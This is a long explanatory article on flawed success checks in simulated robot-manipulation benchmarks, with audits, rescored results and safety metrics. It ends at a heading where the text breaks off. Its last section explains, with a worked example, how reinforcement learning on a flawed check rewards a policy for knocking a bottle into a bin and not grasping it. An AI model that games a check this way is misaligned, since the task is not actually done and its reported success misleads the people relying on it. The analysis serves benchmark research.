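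| Place Bread Basket (RoboTwin) | In some versions, pick up the bread with both arms | One arm does the work | Where the bread ends up |
| Place Bread Skillet (RoboTwin) | In some versions, carry the bread with the left arm | The right arm carries it | Nothing about which arm carried it |
| Select Painting (VLABench) | Grasp a painting | The robot presses a button | Whether the button was pressed |

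A robot fails the test if it follows the first instruction exactly or if it grasps the painting. In the two bread tasks, a robot can pass while ignoring the part of the instruction about its arms.

These conflicts arise partly because each task has one check but many instructions. RoboTwin uses a language model to generate varied wordings, and VLABench uses one to rewrite its instructions. The check is right only if every wording describes the same task. If a new wording leaves out the handover, the check still requires it.

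A repair can change the check, the instruction, or both. For "Handover Block", Chen and colleagues changed the check to test only what the instruction specifies, and π0.5's success rate rose from 18% to 29%. For "Blocks Ranking Size", they rewrote the instruction because it left out part of the required order. The success rate rose from 21% to 27%, which could be chance if there were about 100 episodes. For "Place Bread Skillet", they matched the instruction to the demonstrations and added a test of which arm the robot used. This lowered π0.5's success rate from 42% to 35% but moved it from third to first among the four versions of the policy, because the fast versions' success rates fell more.

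If a benchmark compares imitation methods that all learn from the same demonstrations, it is fair to require what every demonstration shows, even if the instruction doesn't mention it. But researchers also use these benchmarks to test whether policies follow instructions. During an episode the policy receives only observations and the instruction, so a policy trained on other data has no way to find out about the extra requirement.

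### Missing conditions

Some checks leave out part of the instruction, like the one that counts an attempt as a success even if the robot never shakes the bottle. Song and colleagues found other omissions in RoboTwin 2.0. One instruction says to build a stack at the centre of the table, but the check accepts a stack built elsewhere. The check for "adjust bottle" doesn't test the bottle's orientation.

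Omissions like these had little effect on the scores of trained policies. When Song and colleagues rescored five policies, missing conditions accounted for 18 of the 205 changed verdicts: 9 for π0.5, 4 for Evo-1, 3 for X-VLA, 2 for LingBot-VLA 2.0 and none for LingBot-VA. The rescored episodes continued past the original verdict, so in these 18 the robot never met the missing condition. The number is probably small because the policies imitate experts who do the whole task. Reinforcement learning on the same check would not reward a policy for shaking the bottle.

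### Conditions that nobody stated

In RoboTwin's "Place Shoe", the instruction is to pick up a shoe and put it on a mat. The toe points left in all the scripted demonstrations, and the check requires this too. In two attempts that Chen and colleagues show from the same starting scene, the original π0.5 put the shoe on the mat with the toe pointing right and failed, while DP-Cache-Fast put it there with the toe to the left and passed. When they changed the check to accept both directions, the original policy's success rate rose from 65% to 74%, while the three fast versions each gained only one percentage point. The original went from 3 points behind DP-Cache-Fast to 5 ahead.

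All four versions use the same trained network, so they learned from the same demonstrations. The shortcuts that speed up the fast versions seem to have made the less common placement rarer, which looked like an improvement under the original check.

"Pick dual bottles", with its unstated rule about the centre of the table, is a similar case, as are "Rotate QRCode" and VLABench's "Select Mahjong". "Rotate QRCode" requires the object to be at table height and the gripper to have let go. Without these conditions, π0.5's success rate rises from 56% to 66%. The instruction for "Select Mahjong" is to pick up a tile, but the tile must also end on a mat. Without the mat condition, the success rate rises from 18% to 35%.

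Sometimes the unstated condition concerns a difference that nobody could see. RoboDojo rejects a digit 8 that is in the right place but has been given a half turn, although it looks the same either way. Song and colleagues found the same problem with a tile showing an arithmetic operator and with a tape measure. The check compares the object's angle with one target angle and gets an error of 180°. For an object that looks the same *n* times in a full turn, the visible error is instead

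smallest value of |δ − *k* × 360°/*n*| for *k* = 0, 1, …, *n*,

where δ is the measured difference, between 0° and 360°. With *n* = 2, an 8 turned by 180° has an error of zero, and one turned by 185° has an error of 5°.

A single unstated condition can hide most of a policy's successes on a task. On "move stapler pad", the original check counted no successes for Evo-1, while the repaired check, which ignores the angle, counted most episodes as successes. Song and colleagues found 30 silent failures across the five policies, 13 of them for Evo-1. Evo-1 ran about 20 episodes per task, so the stapler task probably accounts for nearly all of its 13. The 30 also include completed tasks that the check marked as failures because a gripper command stopped short of a threshold.

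The "adjust bottle" check has both kinds of error. It doesn't test the bottle's orientation, and it limits how far left or right the bottle may end up, depending on where it started. Chen and colleagues point out that the instruction only calls for grasping and lifting.

When Song and colleagues repair a check, they remove every condition that the instruction doesn't mention. This rule can't be applied quite literally. A person who asks for a mug under a coffee machine doesn't add "the right way up", yet Song and colleagues count an upside-down mug as a phantom success. Their definition leaves the decision to a person who reads the instruction and looks at the scene. That person knows that coffee can't go into an upside-down mug, but that a shoe on a mat is equally useful whichever way it points. "Rotate QRCode" is less clear, because some people would expect a robot that has turned an object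 to put it down again without being told.

### Does it matter how the bottle got there?

Many of these disagreements come down to whether a check should test only the result or also the way the robot achieved it. The argument for testing only the result has three premises:

1. Someone who gives a robot an instruction wants the world to be in a certain state, such as a bottle being in a bin.
2. Every route to that state is as good as any other.
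3. A check should test only what that person wants.

If all three are true, unexpected methods are legitimate, and any condition on the method can only fail good attempts. "Place Shoe" and "pick dual bottles" support this position, since both checks required one particular way of doing the task. Testing only the result also lets a policy find a better method than the expert's.

Opponents can accept the third premise and reject the other two. They can argue against the first that words such as "shake", "pick up" and "with the left arm" describe an action rather than a state, and against the second that some routes cause harm that the person would mind even without having mentioned it.

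The shaken bottle is a counterexample to the first premise. After the robot has shaken a rigid bottle and put it down, every position and angle can be the same as before, so no test of the final state can detect the shaking. Even if the person really wants the contents to be mixed, which is a state, a simulator that treats the bottle as a solid object has no contents to test, so the motion is the best evidence available.

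RoboTwin's "Put Bottles Dustbin" gives a case that is harder to judge, in which a fast version of π0.5 knocked a bottle off the table and into the region that counts as the bin. The robot did not follow the instruction, which says to pick the bottle up. However, getting the bottle into the bin is still a meaningful request without the pickup, while nothing is left of "shake the bottle" without the shaking. Someone who just wanted a clear table might be satisfied. The risk of damage is also a weak reason to call the run a failure, because the instruction is to drop the bottle, and a bottle dropped from above the bin falls at least as far as one that rolls off the table.

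A better reason to reject the knocked bottle is that researchers treat a success rate as evidence of a skill that will also work in other scenes. If the bin is moved, a policy that can pick up a bottle may still succeed, but a bottle knocked off the table would probably miss. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that such accidents don't affect all policies equally. Assuming each version ran 100 episodes, the three fast versions lost 16 of their 82 successes when the gripper was required to have been above the bin first, while the original lost none of its 24.

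The stricter test can also give the wrong result. A robot that picked up a bottle and tossed it into the bin from the side would fail, because its gripper was never above the bin.

The argument from harm is much stronger for VLABench's "Select Drink" task, which can count a dropped drink as a success. Few people who ask for a drink would be satisfied with a carton on the floor. All four versions of the policy had fewer successes when the test required a controlled removal.

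### Successful episodes that do harm

Researchers have begun to measure how often successful episodes involve harm. Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeVLA-Bench*, left the tasks and success checks of LIBERO and RoboCasa365 as they were and added a second verdict on safety. An episode is unsafe if it breaks any of these limits at any time:

| What the program monitors | Limit |
|---|---|
| Contact force between arm and furniture, between held object and furniture, or between any two monitored bodies | 200 N |
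| Movement of an object that isn't part of the task | 5 mm |
| Tilt of an object while the robot carries it | 15° |
| Downward slip of an object in the gripper | 2 cm |
| Torque at a robot joint | 87 N·m |
| Contact of the robot with itself | none allowed |

The program applies a limit only where it makes sense. For example, it applies no tilt limit when the robot has to slide a bottle into a wine rack.

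Fan and colleagues tested 18 policies on LIBERO for 800 episodes each and nine policies on RoboCasa365 for 900 episodes each. Fifteen of the LIBERO policies succeeded more than 90% of the time, but 18% to 28% of their episodes were unsafe. On RoboCasa365, 38% to 56% of each policy's successes were unsafe.

How much this changes a ranking depends on how one combines the two verdicts. The policy Xiaomi-Robotics-1 has the highest success rate on RoboCasa365, at 81.9%, but ranks sixth of nine in the share of safe episodes, which includes failures in which the robot did no harm. If one counts only episodes that were both successful and safe, its rate drops to 44.2%, but it still ranks first, ahead of WorldDreamer at 37.2%.

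These rates depend heavily on the force limit. The 200 N figure comes from a standard for robots that work next to people, and there are no people in these scenes. Averaged over policies, the share of successes that were unsafe changes with the limit as follows:

| Force limit | LIBERO | RoboCasa365 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 N | 37.2% | 71.1% |
| 200 N | 19.6% | 45.9% |
| 500 N | 10.5% | 25.5% |

Many of the force violations are also very short. In a typical LIBERO episode with such a violation, the force exceeds 200 N for a single control step of 50 ms. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the size of these peaks depends partly on the physics engine. Counting only forces that last at least two steps removes 64% of the force violations on LIBERO and 30% on RoboCasa365. Even then, 26% to 46% of each policy's successes on RoboCasa365 are unsafe.

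A true-or-false verdict treats a contact of 201 N like one of 500 N, so Fan and colleagues also score severity. For contact force *F*, the score is

min(1, (*F* − 200 N) / 200 N) if *F* is above 200 N, and 0 otherwise.

A 250 N contact scores 0.25, and a contact of 400 N or more scores 1. The other measured limits have similar scales, and each episode receives the worst of its scores. On RoboCasa365, the policy π0 has the smallest share of unsafe successes but the highest average severity. OopsieVerse, another 2026 benchmark, estimates damage instead. As Fan and colleagues describe it, the simulator converts impacts, heat and liquid into a loss of "health" for each object, and a completion is safe only if every object's health stays above 95 out of 100.

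Some of the violations may occur because the task is very hard to do gently or the limit is too strict for it. When a robot moves an object from a drawer to the counter in RoboCasa365, every successful episode of every policy is unsafe. On 26 of the 58 tasks where at least three policies succeeded, every policy that succeeded had at least one unsafe success.

The problem also occurs outside simulation. In a small trial with a real arm, the researchers judged two kinds of violation from video and found that 4 of the 26 successful episodes were unsafe.

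### Policies that are safe because they do nothing

Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ManiGuard*, designed 200 household tasks with safety rules separate from the goal. Many of the rules forbid dropping objects or knocking them over. Others concern the order of actions, which no test of the final state can check. For example, the robot must close a jar before lifting it. In temporal logic, the rule is

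(not lifted) W closed,

where W stands for "weak until": the jar must not be lifted until it is closed. "Weak" means that the jar doesn't ever have to be closed. A robot that never touches the jar satisfies the rule.

A safety rate is misleading on its own. Three policies that had not been trained on these tasks broke no rule in 78% to 83% of episodes, but they succeeded in less than 2%. In half to four-fifths of the safe episodes, the robot never touched an object that mattered to the task. When the robot did touch one, it broke a rule 30% to 54% of the time.

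Peng and colleagues therefore split the violation rate into two factors:

share of episodes with a violation = share in which the robot touches a relevant object × share of those with a violation.

For π0.5 without training on the tasks, the overall rate is 41% × 54% ≈ 22%. After training on demonstrations that were both successful and safe, it is 84% × 21% ≈ 18%. The trained policy touched things much more safely but twice as often, so the overall rate hardly changed.

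Even after this training, each policy broke a rule in between 6% and 21% of its successful episodes. π0 and π0.5 succeeded at almost the same rate (32.0% and 31.8%), but π0 broke a rule in 23.8% of its episodes and π0.5 in 17.5%.

Stating the safety rule in the instruction helped with some tasks. The researchers trained separate copies of three policies with and without the rule in the instruction. Among episodes in which the robot touched something, stating the rule raised the share that were safe by 11 to 13 percentage points for all three policies in the jar tasks. In tasks that involved stacking, it lowered that share by 7 to 8 points for two of them. Stating the rule makes the instruction match the check, but a policy may still break the rule.

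Peng and colleagues also compared simulated and real episodes in 12 matched settings, with 30 attempts in each. The correlation between simulated and real results was 0.91 for success rates but only 0.09 for violation rates. The real scenes matched the simulated ones only approximately, and a human operator, rather than the program, judged the violations, which may explain part of the difference. Still, a simulated violation rate seems to be a poor guide to how often a real robot would break the same rules.

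### Measuring quality separately

Some differences in manner do not concern safety. *RoboEval* (Wang, Ung and colleagues, 2025) recorded 13 measures besides the success rate for six policies on eight two-armed tasks. These include the length of the hand's path, collisions, slips, how well the arms move together, and jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, which is high when a motion is rough.

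In "Pack Box", π0.5 succeeded in 54% of episodes and ACT, a policy trained only for that task, in 48%, a difference that could easily be chance. But π0.5's hands travelled 4.6 m on average, while ACT's travelled 1.7 m with a quarter of the jerk. In "Stack Two Blocks", GR00T succeeded in 4% of episodes and Diffusion Policy in 6%, but GR00T's arms hit each other or the robot's own body 23.6 times per episode, compared with 2.0 for Diffusion Policy.

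The policy with the highest success rate on a task was best on other measures in only 34 of 104 comparisons. Wang and colleagues conclude that success is a poor proxy for overall quality. But a policy chosen at random from the six would lead in only about 17 comparisons, so success has some connection to the other measures. The averages include failed episodes, so they describe how a policy moves in general rather than how it moves when it succeeds. Some of the measures are also hard to interpret. For example, ACT's motions had less jerk than the human operators' on every task, although the humans were much faster and took shorter paths.

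Shukla and colleagues instead sort successes into types. In their placing tasks, the robot succeeds whether it releases the object within 15 cm of the goal ("place in goal") or lets it fall from farther away ("drop to goal"). Their simulator doesn't model breakage, so both end in the same state, but they prefer placing because a dropped object could be damaged. The labels let people choose which behavior to include in a training set.

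Policies were trained on three sets of demonstrations of putting away groceries: one with only placing, one with only dropping, and one with an equal mixture. The placing-only policy placed objects about three times as often as it dropped them, and the dropping-only policy dropped them a little over twice as often as it placed them. The policy trained on the mixture dropped objects more often than it placed them, perhaps because opening the gripper is easier to learn than lowering the arm precisely. Learning to place did not consistently lower the success rate. The placing-only policy succeeded 46% of the time in the apartments used for training and 54% in new ones, compared with 49% and 51% for the dropping-only policy.

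## What audits of benchmarks have found

Single cases like the straw across the cup show that a check can be wrong, but not how many checks are wrong, how often trained policies run into the errors, or whether the errors change which policy scores highest. Two audits from late 2026 give the best figures so far. One used a language model to search three benchmarks for wrong verdicts, and the other began with policies that scored suspiciously well.

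### How SimAudit searches for errors

SimAudit, the program that Song and colleagues built, works through each task in four stages:

1. **Read.** A language model receives the instruction, the code of the success check, the loop that runs the episodes, and the scripted expert if the benchmark has one. It first writes down what the instruction requires, using only the instruction, and then what the check accepts, using only the code. This keeps the code from influencing how the model understands the task.
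2. **Guess.** The model proposes up to four states in which the check and a person would disagree. For each one, it predicts the verdict and names the line of code responsible.
3. **Stage.** The model writes a short program that produces the state in the unmodified simulator, with the benchmark's own robot motions where possible. SimAudit runs the original check on the result.
4. **Review.** SimAudit runs the program again with cameras aimed at the objects. A second model sees the instruction, the pictures and the verdict, but never the code, and decides whether the verdict is wrong.

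The review is necessary because the same model guesses an error and writes the program meant to demonstrate it. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey of language models that write programs for robots, describes a similar risk. If one model writes both a program and its check, the program can pass even though both are based on a misreading of the task. In SimAudit, a program might put an object below the table top and still get the predicted verdict.

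Song and colleagues count a defect only if the pictures clearly show that the verdict is wrong and the robot could have reached the state, so a cup that the program has left floating in mid-air doesn't count. Several states that reveal the same flaw in one task count as one defect.

The audit covered 142 tasks in RoboTwin 2.0, RoboCasa365 and RoboDojo. The model proposed 568 states, four per task, and the check gave the predicted verdict in 183 of them. After review and the removal of duplicates, there were 61 known defects, 40 of them phantom successes and 21 silent failures. They affected 49 tasks, about a third of those audited. The search cost $0.78 per task in model fees, or about $110 in total.

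The review rejected most of the defects the first model reported. On RoboTwin 2.0, 91 predictions came true, but the reviewer accepted only 31 as defects. The reviewer rejected 37 because the state could occur only if the program moved objects directly, 19 because the pictures contradicted the claim or showed a reasonable success, 3 because the pictures didn't show the claimed state, and 1 because it was a duplicate.

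Two people then examined all 61 defects and agreed that the verdict was wrong in every case. They also checked 50 randomly chosen cases from the roughly 120 that the reviewer had rejected, and found no real defects. The reviewer could still have wrongly rejected up to about five. The count of 61 is a minimum, because these checks could not find defects that the model never guessed, or guessed but could not stage.

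### Too generous in one benchmark, too strict in another

The three benchmarks have different kinds of errors:

| Benchmark | Missing condition | Unstated requirement | Proxy signal | Loose geometry | Transient success | All defects | Phantom successes | Silent failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboTwin 2.0 | 10 | 5 | 15 | 0 | 1 | **31** | 20 | 11 |
| RoboCasa365 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 8 | 2 | **18** | 17 | 1 |
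| RoboDojo | 0 | 9 | 1 | 2 | 0 | **12** | 3 | 9 |
| All three | 17 | 15 | 16 | 10 | 3 | **61** | 40 | 21 |

The cause of a defect usually determines whether it produces phantom successes or silent failures. Missing conditions, loose geometry and transient successes produce only phantom successes, and unstated requirements produce only silent failures. Proxy signals, such as the commanded gripper value, produce both kinds of error, with 10 phantom successes and 6 silent failures.

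RoboCasa365's success checks can pass attempts that haven't completed the task. Of its 18 defects, 15 are missing conditions or loose geometry, and many come from its shared placement functions. RoboDojo's checks can fail attempts that did what the instruction asked. All nine of its silent failures come from requirements that the instruction doesn't mention, most often the orientation of a symmetrical object.

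Whether simulated success rates are too high therefore depends on the benchmark. Song and colleagues conclude that they are too high for RoboCasa365, partly so for RoboTwin 2.0, and too low for RoboDojo.

### The same episodes scored twice

A count of defects doesn't show how often a trained policy benefits or suffers from them. Song and colleagues therefore repaired the checks and scored each policy's episodes with both versions:

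| Benchmark | Policy | Original check | Repaired check | Change (points) | Verdicts changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboTwin 2.0 | LingBot-VLA 2.0 | 93.9% | 90.8% | −3.1 | 3.3% |
| | LingBot-VA | 93.1% | 90.0% | −3.1 | 3.1% |
| | Evo-1 | 68.3% | 65.5% | −2.7 | 5.2% |
| | X-VLA | 64.9% | 61.6% | −3.4 | 4.7% |
| | π0.5 | 46.2% | 42.3% | −3.9 | 5.6% |
| RoboCasa365 | GR00T N1.5, all training data | 41.2% | 38.8% | −2.4 | 2.4% |
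| | Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | 38.2% | 34.8% | −3.4 | 6.1% |
| | GR00T N1.5, 30% of the data | 37.7% | 33.8% | −3.8 | 5.4% |
| | REKI-2B | 29.8% | 28.2% | −1.5 | 1.5% |
| RoboDojo | Rex-M1 | 35.5% | 40.0% | +4.5 | 4.5% |
| | VPP | 30.0% | 39.1% | +9.1 | 9.1% |
| | Awomo-0.5 | 20.0% | 21.0% | +1.0 | 1.0% |
| | Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | 10.9% | 11.8% | +0.9 | 0.9% |
| | StarVLA (QwenPI) | 5.5% | 9.1% | +3.6 | 3.6% |
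| | StarVLA (QwenOFT) | 0.9% | 5.5% | +4.5 | 4.5% |

The researchers also tested π0.5 and π0 on RoboCasa365, where none of their verdicts changed.

The RoboTwin 2.0 results are the most informative because they cover all 50 tasks. Under the repaired checks, every policy loses between 2.7 and 3.9 points, so the gap between any two policies changes by at most 1.2 points. The changed verdicts are concentrated in 4 to 19 of the 50 tasks, depending on the policy. The repaired checks also rejected a larger share of a weak policy's original successes, 10.2% for π0.5 compared with 3.3% for LingBot-VA.

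In the other two benchmarks, Song and colleagues re-scored only tasks with a known defect, 13 in RoboCasa365 and 11 in RoboDojo. These are about a quarter of the 92 tasks audited in the two benchmarks. If the checks for the rest are correct, repairs would change the averages over all tasks by only about a quarter as much as they changed the averages over the re-scored tasks.

The samples are also small. On RoboDojo, the researchers used ten starting layouts for each of the 11 tasks, or 110 episodes in all, and VPP's 9.1% is ten of them. The repairs cut Rex-M1's lead over VPP from six episodes to one. No policy overtook another on any of the three benchmarks, but a one-episode lead is too small to show that Rex-M1 is better.

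### How errors cancel

Phantom successes and silent failures partly cancel in a success rate. Suppose a policy really succeeds in 40% of episodes, and the check rejects 10% of the true successes and accepts 5% of the true failures. Then

reported rate = 0.40 × 0.90 + 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.36 + 0.03 = 39%,

wrong verdicts = 0.40 × 0.10 + 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.04 + 0.03 = 7%.

The reported rate is off by only one point, although one verdict in 14 is wrong. Evo-1's results on RoboTwin 2.0 show the same effect. Under the repaired checks, about 4.0% of its episodes changed from success to failure and 1.2% changed from failure to success, so 5.2% of the verdicts changed but the score fell by only 2.7 points.

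For researchers who use only the average, such cancelling may seem harmless. But it depends on the policy's true success rate *t*. With the same two error rates,

reported rate = 0.05 + 0.85 × *t*.

The measured success rate equals the true rate, *t*, only when *t* is one third. A policy with a true success rate of 10% scores 13.5%, and one with a true rate of 80% scores 73%. The check overstates rates below one third and understates rates above it, and it shrinks a true gap of 10 points between two policies to 8.5.

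A check with these error rates still ranks policies correctly if the rates are the same for every policy. If they differ, the order can change. For example, policy B might succeed in 38% of episodes, 2 points less than the policy above (policy A), but rarely do the task in a way that the check wrongly rejects. If the check rejects only 2% of B's true successes and accepts the same 5% of its failures, B's reported rate is 40.3%, which is 1.3 points higher than A's.

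### Twenty-two bugs in seven benchmarks

Chen and colleagues started from tasks on which a fast version of π0.5 scored higher than the original. For each task, they first checked that both versions had received the same scene and instruction. They then plotted the paths of the object and the gripper against the acceptance region, and watched video only when the plot looked wrong, since recording every episode would have made the evaluation take 85% longer. When they found a flaw, they looked for it in other tasks that used the same code and in similar parts of other benchmarks.

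They examined RoboTwin, RoboCasa, RoboDojo, VLABench, LIBERO and two extensions of LIBERO, called LIBERO-PRO and LIBERO-Plus, which vary its scenes and instructions. They found 22 bugs:

| What is wrong | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The instruction leaves out something the check requires | 6 | The direction of a shoe's toe |
| The instruction conflicts with the check or the demonstrations | 3 | "Grasp a painting", when the check tests for a pressed button |
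| The policy receives the wrong text | 3 | LIBERO-PRO's instruction is to turn the stove on, but the check requires it to be off |
| The scene starts in an invalid state | 3 | Objects fall from mid-air and bounce off the table |
| Runs with the same settings are not the same | 4 | One RoboTwin scene comes with different instructions |
| A scene depends on what ran before it | 2 | Clutter moves further with each episode |
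| A saved scene comes back without its targets | 1 | A saved success counts as a failure when reloaded |

Only the nine bugs in the first two rows are direct mismatches between an instruction and its check or demonstrations. Most of the others would distort scores even if every check were perfect, and some have large effects.

The clearest example is LIBERO-PRO, where the program took the instruction from an old file name instead of the updated task. With the correct instructions, π0.5's success rate on one group of tasks rose from 0.4% to 53.2%. Before the correction, a robot that did exactly what it was told would have been marked as failing. That episode would count as a silent failure, even though the check correctly tested for the task the designers intended.

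Another bug let a robot succeed without doing anything. In RoboCasa's "ArrangeDrinkware", the robot has to move objects from one counter to another, but the program sometimes chose the same counter as both start and destination, so the success check passed before the robot moved. When Chen and colleagues replaced these scenes, π0.5's success rate fell from 20% to 0%, so it had apparently never done the task.

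The version of the physics engine, MuJoCo, can also affect success rates. LIBERO doesn't specify which version to install, and different versions produce slightly different camera images. Switching from version 3.8.1 to 3.3.2 raised π0.5's success rate from 62% to 88% on a task that involves picking up a bowl.

Chen and colleagues list four design limitations separately, because the code involved works as its designers intended. The first two make success checks too permissive. Some checks don't test how the robot achieved the result, and many depend on a single fixed threshold. The other two are unrealistic object masses and a difference in how simulated and real robots process a policy's commands. On "pick dual bottles", for example, the commands from ProbeFlow, the fast version of a policy, had 2.16 times as much jerk as the original version's, yet the simulated arm moved slightly more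 smoothly. On a real arm, ProbeFlow's motion had 1.43 times as much jerk as the original's, which a success check on the simulated robot would not reveal.

### Objects that weigh almost nothing

RoboTwin's code gives movable objects the default mass of 10 grams in more than 60% of the places where it creates them. The hammer in "Beat Block Hammer" has a mass of 1 gram, while a real one weighs about 600 grams. LIBERO and RoboCasa calculate most objects' masses from their collision shapes, using a density one-tenth that of water, so one of LIBERO's plates weighs 11.5 grams instead of about 150.

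Chen and colleagues corrected some of these masses and ran the policies again. The table compares π0.5 with the fastest of the three fast versions:

| Task | Mass of the object | Original π0.5 | DP-Cache-Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place Fan (RoboTwin) | 10 → 600 g | 40% → 38% | 61% → 33% |
| Beat Block Hammer (RoboTwin) | 1 → 600 g | 79% → 27% | 87% → 19% |
| Stack Blocks Three (RoboTwin) | 10 → 50 g | 26% → 34% | 26% → 31% |
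| Mug Placement in Microwave (LIBERO) | 31 → 300 g | 94% → 60% | 98% → 56% |
| Plate Pushing (LIBERO) | 12 → 150 g | 100% → 86% | 100% → 90% |

The check is the same before and after the fan's mass changes, and the difference in results comes from the physics. With a friction coefficient of 0.3, each of two fingers must press with almost 10 N to hold a 600-gram fan, 60 times the force needed for a 10-gram one. In one recorded episode, the robot gripped the fan near its edge. That grip held the light fan, but the heavy one slipped out and fell.

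On "Place Fan", the correction moved DP-Cache-Fast from 21 points ahead of the original version to 5 points behind. If each version ran about 100 episodes, the standard error of the difference is again about 7 points, so the 21-point lead was very unlikely to be chance, but the 5-point deficit could easily be. The correction therefore removed the fast version's advantage without showing that the original version is better.

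The lower scores also don't measure how hard the tasks are with realistic masses, because the policies had learned from demonstrations with light objects. When Chen and colleagues trained π0.5 further on 100 demonstrations with the heavy fan, its success rate rose from 38% to 53%, higher than its rate with the light one. DP-Cache-Fast rose from 33% to 45%. More mass doesn't always make a task harder, either. All four versions stacked three blocks more often when the blocks were heavier, perhaps because heavy blocks are harder to knock over.

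### Do the rankings really reverse?

Song and colleagues found no reversals in policy rankings, while Chen and colleagues report many. The two audits seem to disagree partly because Song and colleagues averaged over many tasks and compared policies that were mostly several points apart. Chen and colleagues compared four versions of one policy, often on a single task, where a small change is enough to reorder them.

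Several of the reversals are also tiny. In six comparisons, the original π0.5 moved into first place after a bug fix but led by one percentage point or less. One of these comparisons was on the LIBERO-PRO tasks where its success rate rose by 52.8 points. The fast versions rose by almost as much, and the original moved from joint last to first with a lead of 0.4 points. The percentages in that comparison are all multiples of 0.2, which is consistent with 500 episodes per version. At that sample size, the lead would be two episodes.

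The way Chen and colleagues chose tasks also makes reversals more likely, because some of the fast versions' wins must have been luck. When a repair affects only the check, researchers can re-score the same recordings. But a repair that changes the instruction, scene or mass requires new episodes, and a version that was lucky the first time will tend to lose its lead even if the repair makes no difference. This can't explain a swing as large as the one on "Place Fan", but it could explain some of the small ones.

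### A system that never saw the demonstrations

Most of the policies in these audits had learned from demonstrations that pass the success check. A system without such training can rely only on the instruction. Chu, Barr and colleagues (2026) tested one such system in *OpenRUA*, the coding agent Claude Code running the language model Claude Opus 5. The agent controls the simulated robot by writing and running its own programs, and it cannot see the success check.

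The researchers then studied 413 of its failed episodes. In 79 of them, the check required something that the instruction didn't state, and in another 19 the check contradicted the instruction. On LIBERO-PRO, these two groups made up 59 of 104 failures. In 14 episodes, for instance, the robot opened a drawer by 62 to 136 mm, but the check required more than 140 mm. The benchmark's demonstrations typically open the drawer by 156 of a possible 160 mm, so a policy that imitates them would pass even though the instruction doesn't give the threshold. In nine other episodes, the instruction was to put the left-hand moka pot of two on the stove, but the check tested the right-hand pot.

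If all 59 of these failures were really successes, the system's score on LIBERO-PRO would rise from 87.0% to 94.4%. The true figure is probably lower, because in seven of the 59 episodes the agent's own final inspection was too coarse. For example, it judged a slightly open drawer to be shut. A person might also judge those episodes to be failures. The researchers assigned the causes by reading transcripts and were unsure about five of the LIBERO-PRO episodes.

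The RoboCasa365 results complicate the conclusion that this benchmark is too lenient. SimAudit found only one silent failure there, yet Chu and colleagues put 38 of 302 failures in the same two groups. Some checks require the gripper to move at least 15 or 25 cm away after letting go, and one requires a scrubbing motion of at least 10 cm. Ten of the 38 again involve too coarse a final inspection, but the rest suggest that SimAudit missed some strict conditions. A benchmark that is lenient with a policy that stops early can still be strict with one that has never seen the demonstrations.

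### Check errors and record claims

How much an error of a few points matters depends on the size of the gains papers report. In *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) examined papers that claimed a new record on a benchmark and compared each paper's new score with the previous best it cited.

Most papers publish only an average, which may not be enough to tell whether a gain is statistically significant. If the new policy succeeds in every episode that the old one did and in a few more, even a small gain can be significant. If the two policies fail in different episodes, the same gain could be chance. Jiang and colleagues considered every set of episode results that would give the two published averages. They call a gain provably significant if it is significant at the 5% level in every set.

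For example, a standard LIBERO task group has ten tasks with 50 episodes each. Suppose the previous record is 95%, or 475 successes in 500 episodes. By the paper's formulas, a lead of one or two episodes can never be significant, and a lead of at least 11 episodes (2.2 points) always is. For leads of 3 to 10 episodes, significance depends on results that most papers don't publish.

The share of record claims that were provably significant varied widely:

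| Benchmark | Provably significant claims |
|---|---|
| SimplerEnv | 19.7% |
| LIBERO | 19.8% |
| RoboCasa | 53.3% |
| RoboTwin 2.0 | 73.7% |

Many of the four-fifths of LIBERO records that didn't pass the test might pass if their episode results were public, so they aren't necessarily due to chance. Jiang and colleagues attribute part of the difference between LIBERO and both RoboCasa and RoboTwin 2.0 to crowding. At least 79 papers reported LIBERO results in March 2026 alone, while the other two benchmarks have fewer results, with larger gaps between scores.

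Gains on LIBERO are often small enough for factors other than the policy to matter. A 26-point change on one task, like the one caused by the MuJoCo version, moves a ten-task average by 2.6 points, more than the lead needed to prove a record in the example. The effect of LIBERO's success checks is still unknown because SimAudit didn't cover that benchmark. On RoboTwin 2.0, repairing the checks changed the gap between two policies by up to 1.2 points, and a shift of that size on LIBERO could decide whether a new policy holds the record.

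A significance test can't detect such a shift, because it is calculated as if every verdict were correct. Running more episodes reduces random error, but the same errors in the success check recur in the new episodes. In the earlier calculation, policy A is better, but policy B scores 1.3 points higher. That difference would probably not be statistically significant with 500 episodes per policy, but it probably would be with 10,000.

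## What happens when policies are trained on the check

A policy that imitates demonstrations exploits a flaw in a success check only by accident, for example when the robot knocks a bottle into the bin while trying to grasp it. Reinforcement learning on the same check makes the policy more likely to repeat any behavior that passes, whether or not the robot did the task.

### What the training maximizes

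If the check is the only source of reward, training searches for the policy with the highest probability of passing it. With *A* for the executions that the check accepts and *T* for those that a reader of the instruction would accept, this probability is

P(*A*) = P(in both *A* and *T*) + P(in *A* but not in *T*).

Phantom successes, where the check passes but the task isn't done, raise the measured success rate as much as true successes do. Silent failures, where the robot does the task but the check doesn't pass, don't count, so training pushes the policy away from them as if the robot had done nothing useful.

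Suppose a robot has to put a bottle in a bin, and the check tests only where the bottle ends up. In 90% of episodes the policy tries to grasp the bottle, which works 30% of the time. In the other 10% it knocks the bottle off the table, which puts it in the bin 80% of the time. After each round of training, the policy uses the two routes in the proportions in which they occurred among the accepted episodes, and its skill at each route stays the same:

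| Rounds of training | Episodes in which the robot knocks the bottle | Success rate according to the check | Bottles grasped and put in the bin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 35% | 27% |
| 1 | 23% | 41% | 23% |
| 2 | 44% | 52% | 17% |
| 3 | 68% | 64% | 10% |
| 5 | 94% | 77% | 2% |

The measured success rate more than doubles while the robot almost stops doing what the instruction says.

The outcome depends on how easily the policy discovers each route and how reliable that route is. If the policy never knocks the bottle at the start, training has no knocking to reinforce, and the share stays at zero. If grasping worked 90% of the time, the knocking would slowly disappear. A flaw is therefore most dangerous early in training or on hard tasks, when the policy is still bad at the intended route. Real training also improves the policy's skill at both routes, so these numbers are only illustrative.

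### Two cases from 2017

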